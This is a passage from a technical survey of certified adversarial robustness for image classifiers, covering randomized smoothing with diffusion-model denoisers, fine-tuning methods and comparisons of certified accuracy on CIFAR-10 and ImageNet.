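With the same kind of ResNet-110 classifier and 10,000 noisy copies, Lee certified 60%, 42%, 28% and 19% of images at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These results match or slightly exceed the white-box results of Salman and colleagues. Lee's denoiser never used the classifier during training, so the fairer comparison is with their black-box results, which it beats by 6 to 22 points. At radius 1.5, however, Lee certified only 6% of images, compared with 13% for the white-box denoisers.

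Carlini and colleagues credit Lee with first studying the connection between smoothing and diffusion models, which are closely related to score networks. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) had used the denoising formula in smoothing slightly earlier, on MNIST, with a learned energy function, which is the negative log density up to a constant.

Pretrained diffusion models have since largely replaced custom denoisers for this purpose, as in Carlini et al. and Sun et al. With these models, the defender doesn't have to train a denoiser, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* identifies as the remaining burden of the original method. Custom denoisers are still used for related problems. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), for example, certifies a network's internal features. It trains a denoiser of about 10 million parameters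 with a reconstruction loss and a variant of the stability loss. This variant compares the features of the denoised and clean images instead of their labels.

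## A pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser

In diffusion denoised smoothing, Carlini and colleagues used a downloaded diffusion model as the denoiser instead of training one. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove Gaussian noise as part of their ordinary training, and good ones were freely available by 2022. By placing one in front of a classifier that had never been trained on noisy images, Carlini and colleagues certified 63% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5, compared with 41% for the best custom denoisers of Salman and colleagues.

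### What a diffusion model learns

Each training step takes a clean image $x$, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, picks a random timestep $t$, and mixes the image with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The constant $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last, so the image fades as the noise grows. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. Solving the same equation for $x$ turns its prediction $\varepsilon_\theta$ into an estimate of the clean image:

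$$\hat x = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

A diffusion model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps, but smoothing only needs the estimate $\hat x$.

### Matching the two kinds of noise

Smoothing adds noise without fading the image, so its noisy copies $x+\delta$ don't yet look like the diffusion model's training inputs. Multiplying a copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ fades the image by the right amount and leaves noise with variance $\alpha_t\sigma^2$. The diffusion model expects variance $1-\alpha_t$. The two are equal when

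$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Noise levels in the smoothing literature assume pixel values from 0 to 1, but the diffusion model uses values from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 on the model's scale, which gives $\alpha_t = 0.5$. Using 0.5 without this conversion would incorrectly give $\alpha_t = 0.8$.

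| Noise level, pixels 0 to 1 | Noise level, pixels −1 to 1 | $\alpha_t$ | Image multiplied by | Noise after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

For the same reason, a radius computed on the wider scale has to be halved, or every certified radius would be twice its correct value. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes agree at a noise level of 1.0 on that scale, the formula gives 2.29. Half of that is 1.14, the radius that ordinary smoothing gives at a noise level of 0.5.

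The remaining task is to find the timestep with the required $\alpha_t$, which a simple numerical search can always do because $\alpha_t$ only decreases over time. In the schedule Nichol and Dhariwal recommended in 2021, the three values in the table lie about 29%, 50% and 70% of the way through. One network therefore covers every noise level, while Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each.

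The base classifier then works as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the image.
2. Multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
3. Run the diffusion model once and compute $\hat x$.
4. Classify $\hat x$ with the ordinary classifier.

CERTIFY repeats these steps 100,000 times and computes the radius as usual.

### Two classifiers, with and without fine-tuning

For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues paired two classifiers with a 50-million-parameter diffusion model that Nichol and Dhariwal had trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

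The larger one is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and computes how each patch relates to all the others. Its developers pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, and a third party fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It labels 97.9% of clean test images correctly.

The other is a Wide-ResNet-28-10, with 28 layers and 36 million parameters. It learned only from CIFAR-10 and reaches 95.2%.

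Neither classifier had been trained on denoised images, which differ slightly from real photographs. In a second experiment, Carlini and colleagues therefore added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, denoised them, and fine-tuned each classifier on the results. The fine-tuned classifiers are no longer off-the-shelf models, but fine-tuning took little computing time compared with the original training.

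The table gives certified accuracy in percent on the full test set. Noise level 0.25 was best at radii up to 0.75, and noise level 0.5 was best at radius 1.0.

| Classifier | External data | Clean, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Clean, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 65.8 |
| ViT | yes | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 77.0 |
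| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 | 74.5 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 | 81.5 |

### Denoiser, extra data and fine-tuning

The differences between the rows help separate the effect of the external data from that of fine-tuning. All figures are percentage points.

| Change | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet to ViT, neither fine-tuned | +6.1 | +7.3 | +5.3 | +6.0 |
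| Wide-ResNet to ViT, both fine-tuned | +2.6 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet | +6.1 | +8.1 | +9.5 | +10.3 |
| Fine-tuning the ViT | +2.6 | +2.5 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Without fine-tuning, the ViT does much better than the Wide-ResNet. Most of this advantage disappears once both classifiers have been fine-tuned on denoised images, and the Wide-ResNet is then slightly ahead at the two larger radii. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the ViT is less affected by the difference between denoised and real images. It is unclear whether this is due to its pretraining on millions of extra images or to its architecture and size, since the two classifiers differ in all three.

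The row for the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet is the most informative because both the classifier and the diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 63.8%, compared with 58% for SmoothAdv without extra data and 63% for SmoothAdv with both adversarial pretraining and self-training. The comparison isn't controlled for model size, because the diffusion model and the Wide-ResNet together have about 50 times as many parameters as a ResNet-110.

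The effect of the denoiser is harder to isolate. The Wide-ResNet without fine-tuning certifies 12 to 15 points more than the white-box custom denoisers at radii up to 0.75, but those denoisers were paired with a weaker classifier. The experiment on training noise mentioned earlier is a more direct test because Carlini and colleagues kept the classifier fixed. For each of the seven diffusion models, the table shows the percentage of denoised images that the unmodified ViT labelled correctly.

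| Noise levels in training | Tested at 0.25 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A denoiser trained on a single noise level is nearly useless at any other. Most of the gain from training on a range of levels comes from covering those between 0 and 1.0. Adding the very heavy noise that image generation needs improves results by less than two points at the lower levels and worsens them by about one point at 1.0.

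Much of the improvement over the earlier custom denoisers seems to come from the training recipe. Anyone could have trained a custom denoiser this way, but diffusion models are already trained this way.

### One denoising step or many

When a diffusion model generates an image, each step estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds slightly less new noise than the step before. The same process can start from a noisy photograph instead of pure noise. It produces much sharper images than a single denoising step, but classifiers recognize them less accurately.

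Carlini and colleagues attribute this to lost information. The network's input on the first pass contains all the information about the original image that survived the noise. Each later step adds random noise, which can only destroy some of that information. In their ImageNet examples at a noise level of 1.0, one pass gives blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while the full loop gives realistic pictures that may show something else.

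Their experiment with a deterministic sampler suggests that the new noise causes the damage, rather than the number of steps. This sampler, which Karras and colleagues published in 2022, turns the noisy image into a clean one without adding random noise. It takes 18 steps and runs the diffusion model 35 times. The table shows the percentage of denoised images that each unmodified classifier labelled correctly, averaged over five runs.

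| Classifier and denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, one pass | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet, deterministic sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT, one pass | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT, deterministic sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

With the sampler, the two classifiers are almost equal. At a noise level of 1.0, the ViT's lead shrinks from 15 points to 0.2. Its advantage after a single pass therefore seems to come mainly from tolerating blurry images, which fits the fine-tuning results.

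These figures measure accuracy on individual noisy copies, and Carlini and colleagues did not report certified accuracy for the sampler. Certification would take up to 35 times as long with the sampler because it evaluates the network 35 times per copy.

### Why heavy noise is still a problem

At a noise level of 1.0, the Wide-ResNet without fine-tuning has a clean accuracy of 33.2% and certifies 13.6% of images at radius 1.0. The noise-trained ResNet-110, a far smaller network, has a clean accuracy of 47% and certifies 22%. The same weakness appears on ImageNet, where diffusion denoised smoothing does much better than SmoothAdv at small radii but certifies only 13.1% of images at radius 3, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv.

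Substituting the noisy image into the formula for $\hat x$ shows how errors enter:

$$\hat x = x + s\,\big(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big),$$

where $s$ is the noise level on the diffusion model's scale. The error in the picture is the error in the predicted noise multiplied by $s$, so the same misjudgment does four times as much damage at a noise level of 1.0 as at 0.25. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives this formula and reports measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, in which the distance between clean and denoised images grew with the noise level.

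Carlini and colleagues suspect, more specifically, that the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image. When noise hides most of an image, many pictures are consistent with what remains, so the diffusion model may fill in features of the wrong class. The classifier would then correctly label the object the model generated instead of the real one.

That can't be the whole explanation. The paper's examples show invented objects mainly in the output of the full loop, which the method doesn't use. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet also raised its certified accuracy at noise level 1.0 and radius 1.0 from 13.6% to 29.9%. Retraining a classifier can't bring back an object that the denoiser has replaced, so much of the original drop in accuracy probably came from the classifier not having been trained on blurred images. Later methods go further in adapting the two networks to each other.

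### The time per certificate

Carlini and colleagues processed 825 images per second through the diffusion model and the ViT on an A100 graphics card. At that speed, 100,000 noisy copies of one test image take 121 seconds, and the full test set takes 14 days on one card for each noise level.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed several methods on one A800 card. Diffusion denoised smoothing took 52 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and an ordinary smoothed classifier took 4 seconds. *DiffSmooth* (2023), a later method that uses the same diffusion model with a ResNet-110, took 214 seconds. Absolute times depend on the hardware and software, but the 13-to-1 ratio between the first two methods gives a fair idea of how much time the denoiser adds.

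Lei and colleagues propose doing without a denoiser. They pretrain a vision transformer to give similar internal representations to copies of an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify noisy images. Certification took 16 seconds per image, and certified accuracy on 500 test images was 61.4% at radius 0.5 and 39.2% at 1.0. The network uses the diffusion model's range of noise levels but generates no images, which again suggests that this range is a valuable part of diffusion training.

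### DensePure: a vote over many denoised images

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, use the full random loop and correct for its randomness by repeating it. They start from a result about what the loop produces. Given a noisy image $z$, an ideal diffusion model returns a clean image $x$ with probability density proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

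where $p(x)$ is the density of natural images. Likely outputs are therefore both natural-looking and close to the input.

Suppose that, for one noisy copy, 70% of this probability belongs to cats and 30% to dogs. A single run of the loop then produces a dog 30% of the time. If the classifier labels the outputs of 40 independent runs and takes the most common label, the result is cat more than 99% of the time. This inner vote makes the base classifier more consistent, which allows a larger certified radius.

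DensePure runs the diffusion model 40 times on each noisy copy, with ten steps per run. The theorem allows a partly random base classifier, so the outer vote over 100,000 noisy copies works as before. DensePure used the same diffusion model and ViT as Carlini and colleagues, with no fine-tuning by the defender, and certified 76.6%, 64.6%, 50.4% and 37.4% of 500 CIFAR-10 test images at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

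How much DensePure gains depends on the baseline. Xiao and colleagues ran the one-pass method on the same 500 images and got 73.8%, 56.2%, 41.6% and 31.0%, which makes DensePure 3 to 9 points better. On the full test set, the one-pass method gets 63.0% at radius 0.5, nearly seven points above their rerun. Sampling error on 500 images is about two points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Compared with the full-test-set results, DensePure gains nothing at radius 0.25, less than two points at 0.5, and about five at the larger radii.

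In the rerun, clean accuracy also rose under heavy noise, from 49.4% to 55.0% at a noise level of 1.0, but fell by about half a point at the lower levels. The gain was also larger with a Wide-ResNet, whose certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 66% to 77%. This is expected if sharper images help most when the classifier handles blur poorly.

Xiao and colleagues found that extra steps raised certified accuracy only when they also took the inner vote, and lowered it otherwise. Lei and colleagues saw the same on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per image. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 61.0% with one pass, 57.0% with a single multi-step run, and 64.6% with a vote over five runs. But at radius 1.0, certified accuracy with the five-run vote was three points lower than with one pass.

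*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an inner vote can also lower clean accuracy. The vote strengthens a correct majority on an easy image, but on a hard one it can turn a slight preference for the wrong label into near certainty. In an ImageNet test at a noise level of 1.5, using five votes instead of one raised the share of images with a correct certificate of any size from 40.0% to 45.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.2%. The test used only 250 images, so a difference of three points is weak evidence.

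Their own method spreads the smoothing noise over many steps. Each step pulls the partly denoised image slightly towards the original, and a calculation from differential privacy tracks how much the original has influenced the result. Once that influence reaches a set limit, a single pass removes the remaining noise. The method reached 44.8% at noise level 1.5, compared with 38.4% for ordinary one-pass denoising, but it was no better at 1.0, where it reached 61.2% compared with 62.0%.

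### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model trained with class labels can classify images without a second network. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares how well the model denoises an image when given each label. A picture of a frog should be easier to reconstruct with the label "frog" than with "truck".

Bayes' theorem makes this precise. If all classes are equally common, the most probable label is the one with the highest likelihood $p(x\mid y)$. Nobody can compute that likelihood exactly, but diffusion models have a known lower bound on its logarithm:

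$$\log p(x\mid y) \;\ge\; -\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(x_t,t,y)-x\big\|_2^2 + C.$$

Here $h(x_t,t,y)$ is the model's estimate of the clean image given the label $y$, $w_t$ is the weight for timestep $t$, and $C$ is the same for every label. The classifier uses the bound in place of the likelihood.

Under smoothing, the classifier never sees the clean image $x$. It receives a copy that already has noise at some timestep $\tau$. Chen and colleagues therefore denoise the copy once without a label, and call the result $\hat x$. They then add heavier noise and score each label by

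$$-\sum_{t>\tau} w_t\,\big\|h(x_t,t,y)-\hat x\big\|_2^2.$$

The label with the highest score gets the vote. They also derived an exact bound for noisy images, but it certified only 77.4% at radius 0.25, compared with 80.7% for the approximate version with the same 100 timesteps.

The Bayesian argument only partly explains the method, since a bound can be valid for each label separately and still rank the labels incorrectly. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the weights $w_t$ prescribed by the theory gave 44.5% accuracy, while the weights used to train the diffusion model gave 94.9%. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved as the weights came closer to the training ones.

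With 1,000 timesteps, the method certified 82.2%, 70.7%, 54.5% and 38.2% of 512 test images at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 91.2% at noise level 0.25. The method used no external data and only one network, a 55-million-parameter diffusion model.

These results may understate the method because they use 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. At noise level 0.25, the classifier can misclassify at most three of the 10,000 copies if it is to certify a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 copies, it could misclassify about 100, which is more than three times the error rate.

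This takes an enormous amount of computation, because the diffusion model must run on every noisy copy once for each of ten labels at each timestep. The table shows how many times each method runs the model to certify one image at one noise level. Chen and colleagues report counts ten times as high for both DensePure and their own method, but multiplying the settings gives the numbers shown here.

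| Method | Noisy copies | Diffusion model runs | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, ViT | 100,000 | 0.1 million | 63.0 | 32.1 |
| One pass, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 100,000 | 0.1 million | 63.8 | 36.4 |
| DensePure, ViT | 100,000 | 40 million | 64.6 | 37.4 |
| Diffusion classifier, 1,000 timesteps | 10,000 | 100 million | 70.7 | 38.2 |

If each run took as long as one image in the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues, DensePure would need about 13 hours per image and the diffusion classifier about 34. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation for their diffusion classifier by using the same noise for all ten labels, which removes much of the randomness from comparing the labels. With 100 timesteps instead of 1,000, certified accuracy fell by only 1.5 points at radius 0.25 and 3 points at radius 1.0. They still describe the benefits as mainly theoretical for now.

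DensePure's extra computation is hard to justify on CIFAR-10 when the classifier can be changed. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet brings one-pass denoising to within about one point of DensePure at every radius. This approach runs the diffusion model one four-hundredth as many times and uses no external data. The diffusion classifier leads the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet by about seven points at radius 0.5, but by less than two points at radius 1.0, which is within the sampling error of a 512-image test.

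## Fitting the denoiser and the classifier to each other

In diffusion denoised smoothing, an off-the-shelf classifier trained only on clean images has to label denoised ones. This mismatch between training and test inputs, called a covariate shift, grows with the noise level. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce it by changing the classifier, the denoiser or the step between them.

### How far denoised images are from clean ones

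The L2 distance between clean and denoised CIFAR-10 images grows with the noise level. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* found the same pattern with LPIPS, which compares a trained network's responses to two images and so follows visual similarity more closely than pixel differences do. The denoised images were still much closer to the clean ones than the noisy copies were, but the remaining difference is largest at the high noise levels that large certified radii require.

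One response is to retrain the denoiser. *Consistency Purification* (2024) uses a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models and turns an image at any noise level into a clean one in a single step. It fine-tunes this model at noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 to minimize the LPIPS distance between the output and the clean image. The feature-based loss in *Feature-Space Smoothing* serves a similar purpose. A multi-scale smoothing method by Jeong and Shin also fine-tunes the diffusion model. But diffusion models are large and take a lot of compute to retrain, so most work on CIFAR-10 adapts the classifier instead.

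### Putting some noise back

*DiffSmooth* leaves both networks unchanged. It uses a classifier already trained for smoothing and adds noise to the denoised images again so that they resemble that classifier's training data. It processes each noisy copy as follows.

1. Run the diffusion model once to get the denoised image $\hat x$.
2. Add $m$ new noise vectors to $\hat x$, at a level $\sigma'$ no higher than the original $\sigma$.
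3. Average the classifier's probabilities over the $m$ images and cast one vote for the most probable label:

$$\arg\max_c \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_c(\hat x+\varepsilon'_i), \qquad \varepsilon'_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma'^2I).$$

The theorem applies to the outer vote as usual.

The local noise amounts to a second round of smoothing, centred on the denoised image. If the inner smoothed classifier had a certified radius larger than the denoiser's error, it would give the clean and denoised images the same label. With $m=21$, the average only approximates the inner smoothed classifier.

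The paper also proves a bound on the distance between the original image and the output of the full denoising process. The bound is too loose to show that denoising brings the image closer to the original, because one of its terms alone is as large as the typical length of the smoothing noise.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three kinds of published ResNet-110 networks: Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks, SmoothAdv networks, and SmoothAdv networks with self-training on the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images. They did not include the networks pretrained on ImageNet32, so nobody seems to have tested adversarial pretraining together with a diffusion denoiser. The table shows certified accuracy in percent on 500 test images, with the best noise level at each radius.

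| Classifier | Denoiser | Local noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | yes | no | 45.8 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| Noise-trained | no | no | 42.8 | 23.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Noise-trained | yes | yes | 59.2 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| SmoothAdv | no | no | 57.2 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| SmoothAdv | yes | yes | 62.8 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv, self-trained | no | no | 63.2 | 39.4 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
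| SmoothAdv, self-trained | yes | yes | 65.6 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
| Best of the smoothing-trained networks | yes | no | 55.0 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 15.4 |

Without the local noise (last row), the denoiser lowers the certified accuracy of the best network at radius 0.5 from 63.2% to 55.0%, probably because these networks learned from noisy images and the denoiser gives them smooth ones. Local noise without the denoiser does not help either. For the noise-trained network at noise level 0.5, it changed certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.0% to between 20.4% and 24.2%, depending on $\sigma'$.

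The full method helps the noise-trained networks most, adding 14 points at radius 1.0, versus about 4 for either kind of SmoothAdv network. The benefits of the denoiser and SmoothAdv therefore partly overlap. With the full method, SmoothAdv's lead over noise training shrinks from 14.6 points to 3.8 at radius 1.0, but it is still 7 points at radius 1.5.

The gains of two to four points over SmoothAdv at larger radii are somewhat uncertain because the full method's result at each radius was selected from nine combinations of noise levels, compared with three for the networks without a denoiser. However, all the methods ran on the same 500 images, which reduces random variation in the comparison.

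The best local noise level depends on the radius. With SmoothAdv networks and smoothing noise of 1.0, local noise of 0.12 gives 52.0% clean accuracy but only 7.6% at radius 2.0, while local noise of 1.0 gives 44.4% and 22.0%. Each setting uses a network trained at its own local noise level, so the classifier differs as well as the noise.

Certifying one image took 240 seconds with $m=21$ and 97 seconds with $m=1$, including 90 seconds of denoising in both cases. Denoising fewer copies and classifying each one several times therefore saves time. With 20,000 noisy copies and $m=5$, the self-trained network still reached 65.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.8% at 1.0. At the measured speeds, that setting takes about 25 seconds per image, a quarter of the time that ordinary one-pass denoising takes with 100,000 copies.

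### Fine-tuning on the copies that still look right

Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on every denoised training image. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that this is harmful when the denoiser has replaced the object with a different one. If a denoised frog looks like a cat, training the classifier to call it a frog makes the classifier less accurate on real cats.

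Their method adapts the confidence-aware training of Jeong, Kim and Shin. It denoises $M$ noisy copies of each training image and keeps the set $S$ of copies that the current classifier labels correctly. If none are correct, it keeps the copy with the highest score for the correct label. The loss is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i\in S}-\log F_y(\hat x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbf 1\big[|S|=M\big]\max_i\max_{\|x'-\hat x_i\|_2\le\rho}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x'),\hat y\big).$$

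The second term is adversarial and applies only when the classifier classifies all $M$ copies correctly. Computing it involves searching around each denoised image for the point where the prediction differs most from $\hat y$, the average prediction over the copies. The search needs gradients only from the classifier, which avoids backpropagating through the diffusion model.

Jang and colleagues used the same vision transformer (ViT) and diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues, and certified the full CIFAR-10 test set with 100,000 copies per image. Certified accuracy was 80.3%, 54.5% and 39.9% at radii 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0, compared with 79.3%, 48.7% and 35.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.7% at noise level 0.25, and from 81.5% to 74.9% at 0.5.

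They also removed parts of the loss at noise level 1.0 and tested the results on 1,000 images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning loss | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| With the adversarial term added | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| With selection of copies as well | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
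| Full loss, adversarial term on every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

At radius 1.5, the adversarial term adds 4.6 points and the selection of copies adds another 1.8. The results in the last row look like those of a classifier that gives almost every image the same label, as some SmoothAdv networks did. Restricting the attack to images that the classifier already classifies well seems to prevent this failure.

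Another experiment casts doubt on whether the rejected copies mostly show the wrong object. When Jang and colleagues used the original classifier to select the copies once, instead of updating the selection during training, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 fell from 23.8% to 16.4%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The classifier must have learned to recognize many of the copies it first rejected, so they probably still showed the right object in an unfamiliar form. Part of the difference arises because updating the selection also applies the adversarial term to more images.

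### Training against the worst noise

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) looks for noise that makes the denoiser's output especially confusing. If $\hat x(\varepsilon)$ is the image that comes out of the denoiser after noise $\varepsilon$, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\varepsilon}\,-\log F_{\phi,y}\big(\hat x(\varepsilon)\big)\Big],$$

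where $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights. The denoiser stays fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning has an average over random noise in place of the maximum.

The objective is adversarial, but the attack changes the noise, not the image. Training cannot find the exact maximum, so it approximates it by taking one gradient step from a random noise vector, which raises or lowers each value by 0.1. Gradients must pass through both networks, so each step requires running the 50-million-parameter diffusion model forwards and backwards.

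Attacking the noise is close to running SmoothAdv through a denoiser with one step and one noise sample. The denoiser receives only the sum of image and noise, so changing a noise value by 0.1 standard deviations has the same effect as changing the pixel value by $0.1\sigma$. At noise level 0.5, one step is equivalent to an image perturbation with an L2 norm of about 2.8, which is larger than the largest attack radius in the SmoothAdv experiments.

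The experiments used a ResNet-110, 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Noise level | Classifier's training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Clean images only | 62.0 | 39.8 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Fine-tuned, random noise | 72.8 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 26.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Fine-tuned, adversarial noise | 75.2 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 32.0 | 0 |
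| 1.0 | Clean images only | 38.6 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | Fine-tuned, random noise | 61.6 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 23.0 |
| 1.0 | Fine-tuned, adversarial noise | 60.0 | 49.0 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 27.2 |

Adversarial noise adds four to six points at radii of 1.0 and above. At noise level 0.25, it adds about four points at radius 0.75 but lowers clean accuracy from 79.0% to 76.4%.

The absolute figures are harder to accept, because fine-tuning with random noise does far better here than elsewhere. At noise level 1.0 and radius 1.5, it gives this ResNet-110 a certified accuracy of 30.2%, while Jang and colleagues got 17.3% from a much larger ViT with the same diffusion model. At radius 1.0, the figure here is 37.6%, while Carlini and colleagues got 29.9% from a Wide-ResNet. These gaps are much larger than the sampling error.

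A mistake in the noise scale is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the best results for the classifier trained only on clean images are within two points of those in *DiffSmooth* at every radius. The discrepancy appears only after fine-tuning. A different fine-tuning schedule might be responsible, but ten points or more is a large gap for a schedule to cause.

The paper's average certified radii are not comparable with those in other papers, because they appear to be averaged over correctly classified images only. At noise level 0.25, the paper reports an average of 0.658 for the adversarially fine-tuned network. The usual average counts misclassified images as zero. It can't exceed 0.61 here, because the network labels 76.4% of images correctly and no radius can be above 0.80 with 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

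### One network that learns across noise levels

Lei and colleagues' robust representation consistency model avoids the shift because it has no separate denoiser. It starts from the path along which a deterministic diffusion sampler turns noise into an image. All points on one path lead to the same clean image, so a robust network should represent them similarly.

Pretraining takes two points on the path that are close together. It approximates them by adding the same noise vector to an image at two neighbouring strengths, $u_i=x_i+t_n\varepsilon_i$ and $v_i=x_i+t_{n-1}\varepsilon_i$. For a batch of $B$ images, the loss for image $i$ is

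$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(g(u_i)\cdot g(v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(g(u_i)\cdot g(v_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $g$ is the network's output scaled to length 1 and $\tau=0.2$. The loss is low when the two versions of an image have similar representations and different images have dissimilar ones. Training that compares examples in this way is called contrastive. A second contrastive loss, on differently cropped and coloured versions of the clean images, keeps the network from relying on trivial features.

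Matching noisy images directly to clean ones worked less well than linking neighbouring noise levels step by step, and it became less effective as the noise increased. Pretraining with an existing contrastive method and added Gaussian noise also gave much lower certified accuracy.

After pretraining, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the network on noisy CIFAR-10 images using Jeong and Shin's consistency regularization. Training a vision transformer from scratch with this loss had been difficult.

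Their reported average gain of 5.3 points over one-pass denoising is for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, their 90-million-parameter network reached 73.4% at radius 0.25, 61.4% at 0.5, 48.0% at 0.75 and 39.2% at 1.0. Their largest reported gain over one-pass denoising is 6.4 points, at radius 0.5, but the baseline is weak. Its figures match the last row of the *DiffSmooth* table above, in which smoothing-trained ResNet-110 networks receive denoised images without local noise. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet of Carlini and colleagues is better than the new network by 1.5 to 3.3 points at the three smaller radii and worse by 2.8 points at radius 1.0.

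The 39.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 came from a network fine-tuned at noise level 1.0 and certified at 0.5. The network fine-tuned and certified at 0.5 reached 36.4%. This differs from Cohen and colleagues' earlier finding that matched noise levels work best. With both levels at 1.0, certified accuracy at the same radius was 29.6%, so pretraining across noise levels did not remove the difficulty with heavy noise.

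The main benefit is that certification takes about a third as long as it does with one-pass denoising. However, pretraining takes a lot of compute. Its 300,000 steps with batches of 2,048 process about 614 million images, three times as many as adversarial pretraining on ImageNet32, and its network is about 50 times as large.

### Teaching a large classifier about noise with few new weights

Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, train a pretrained ViT directly on noisy images but change very little of it. One of their techniques is LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

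$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

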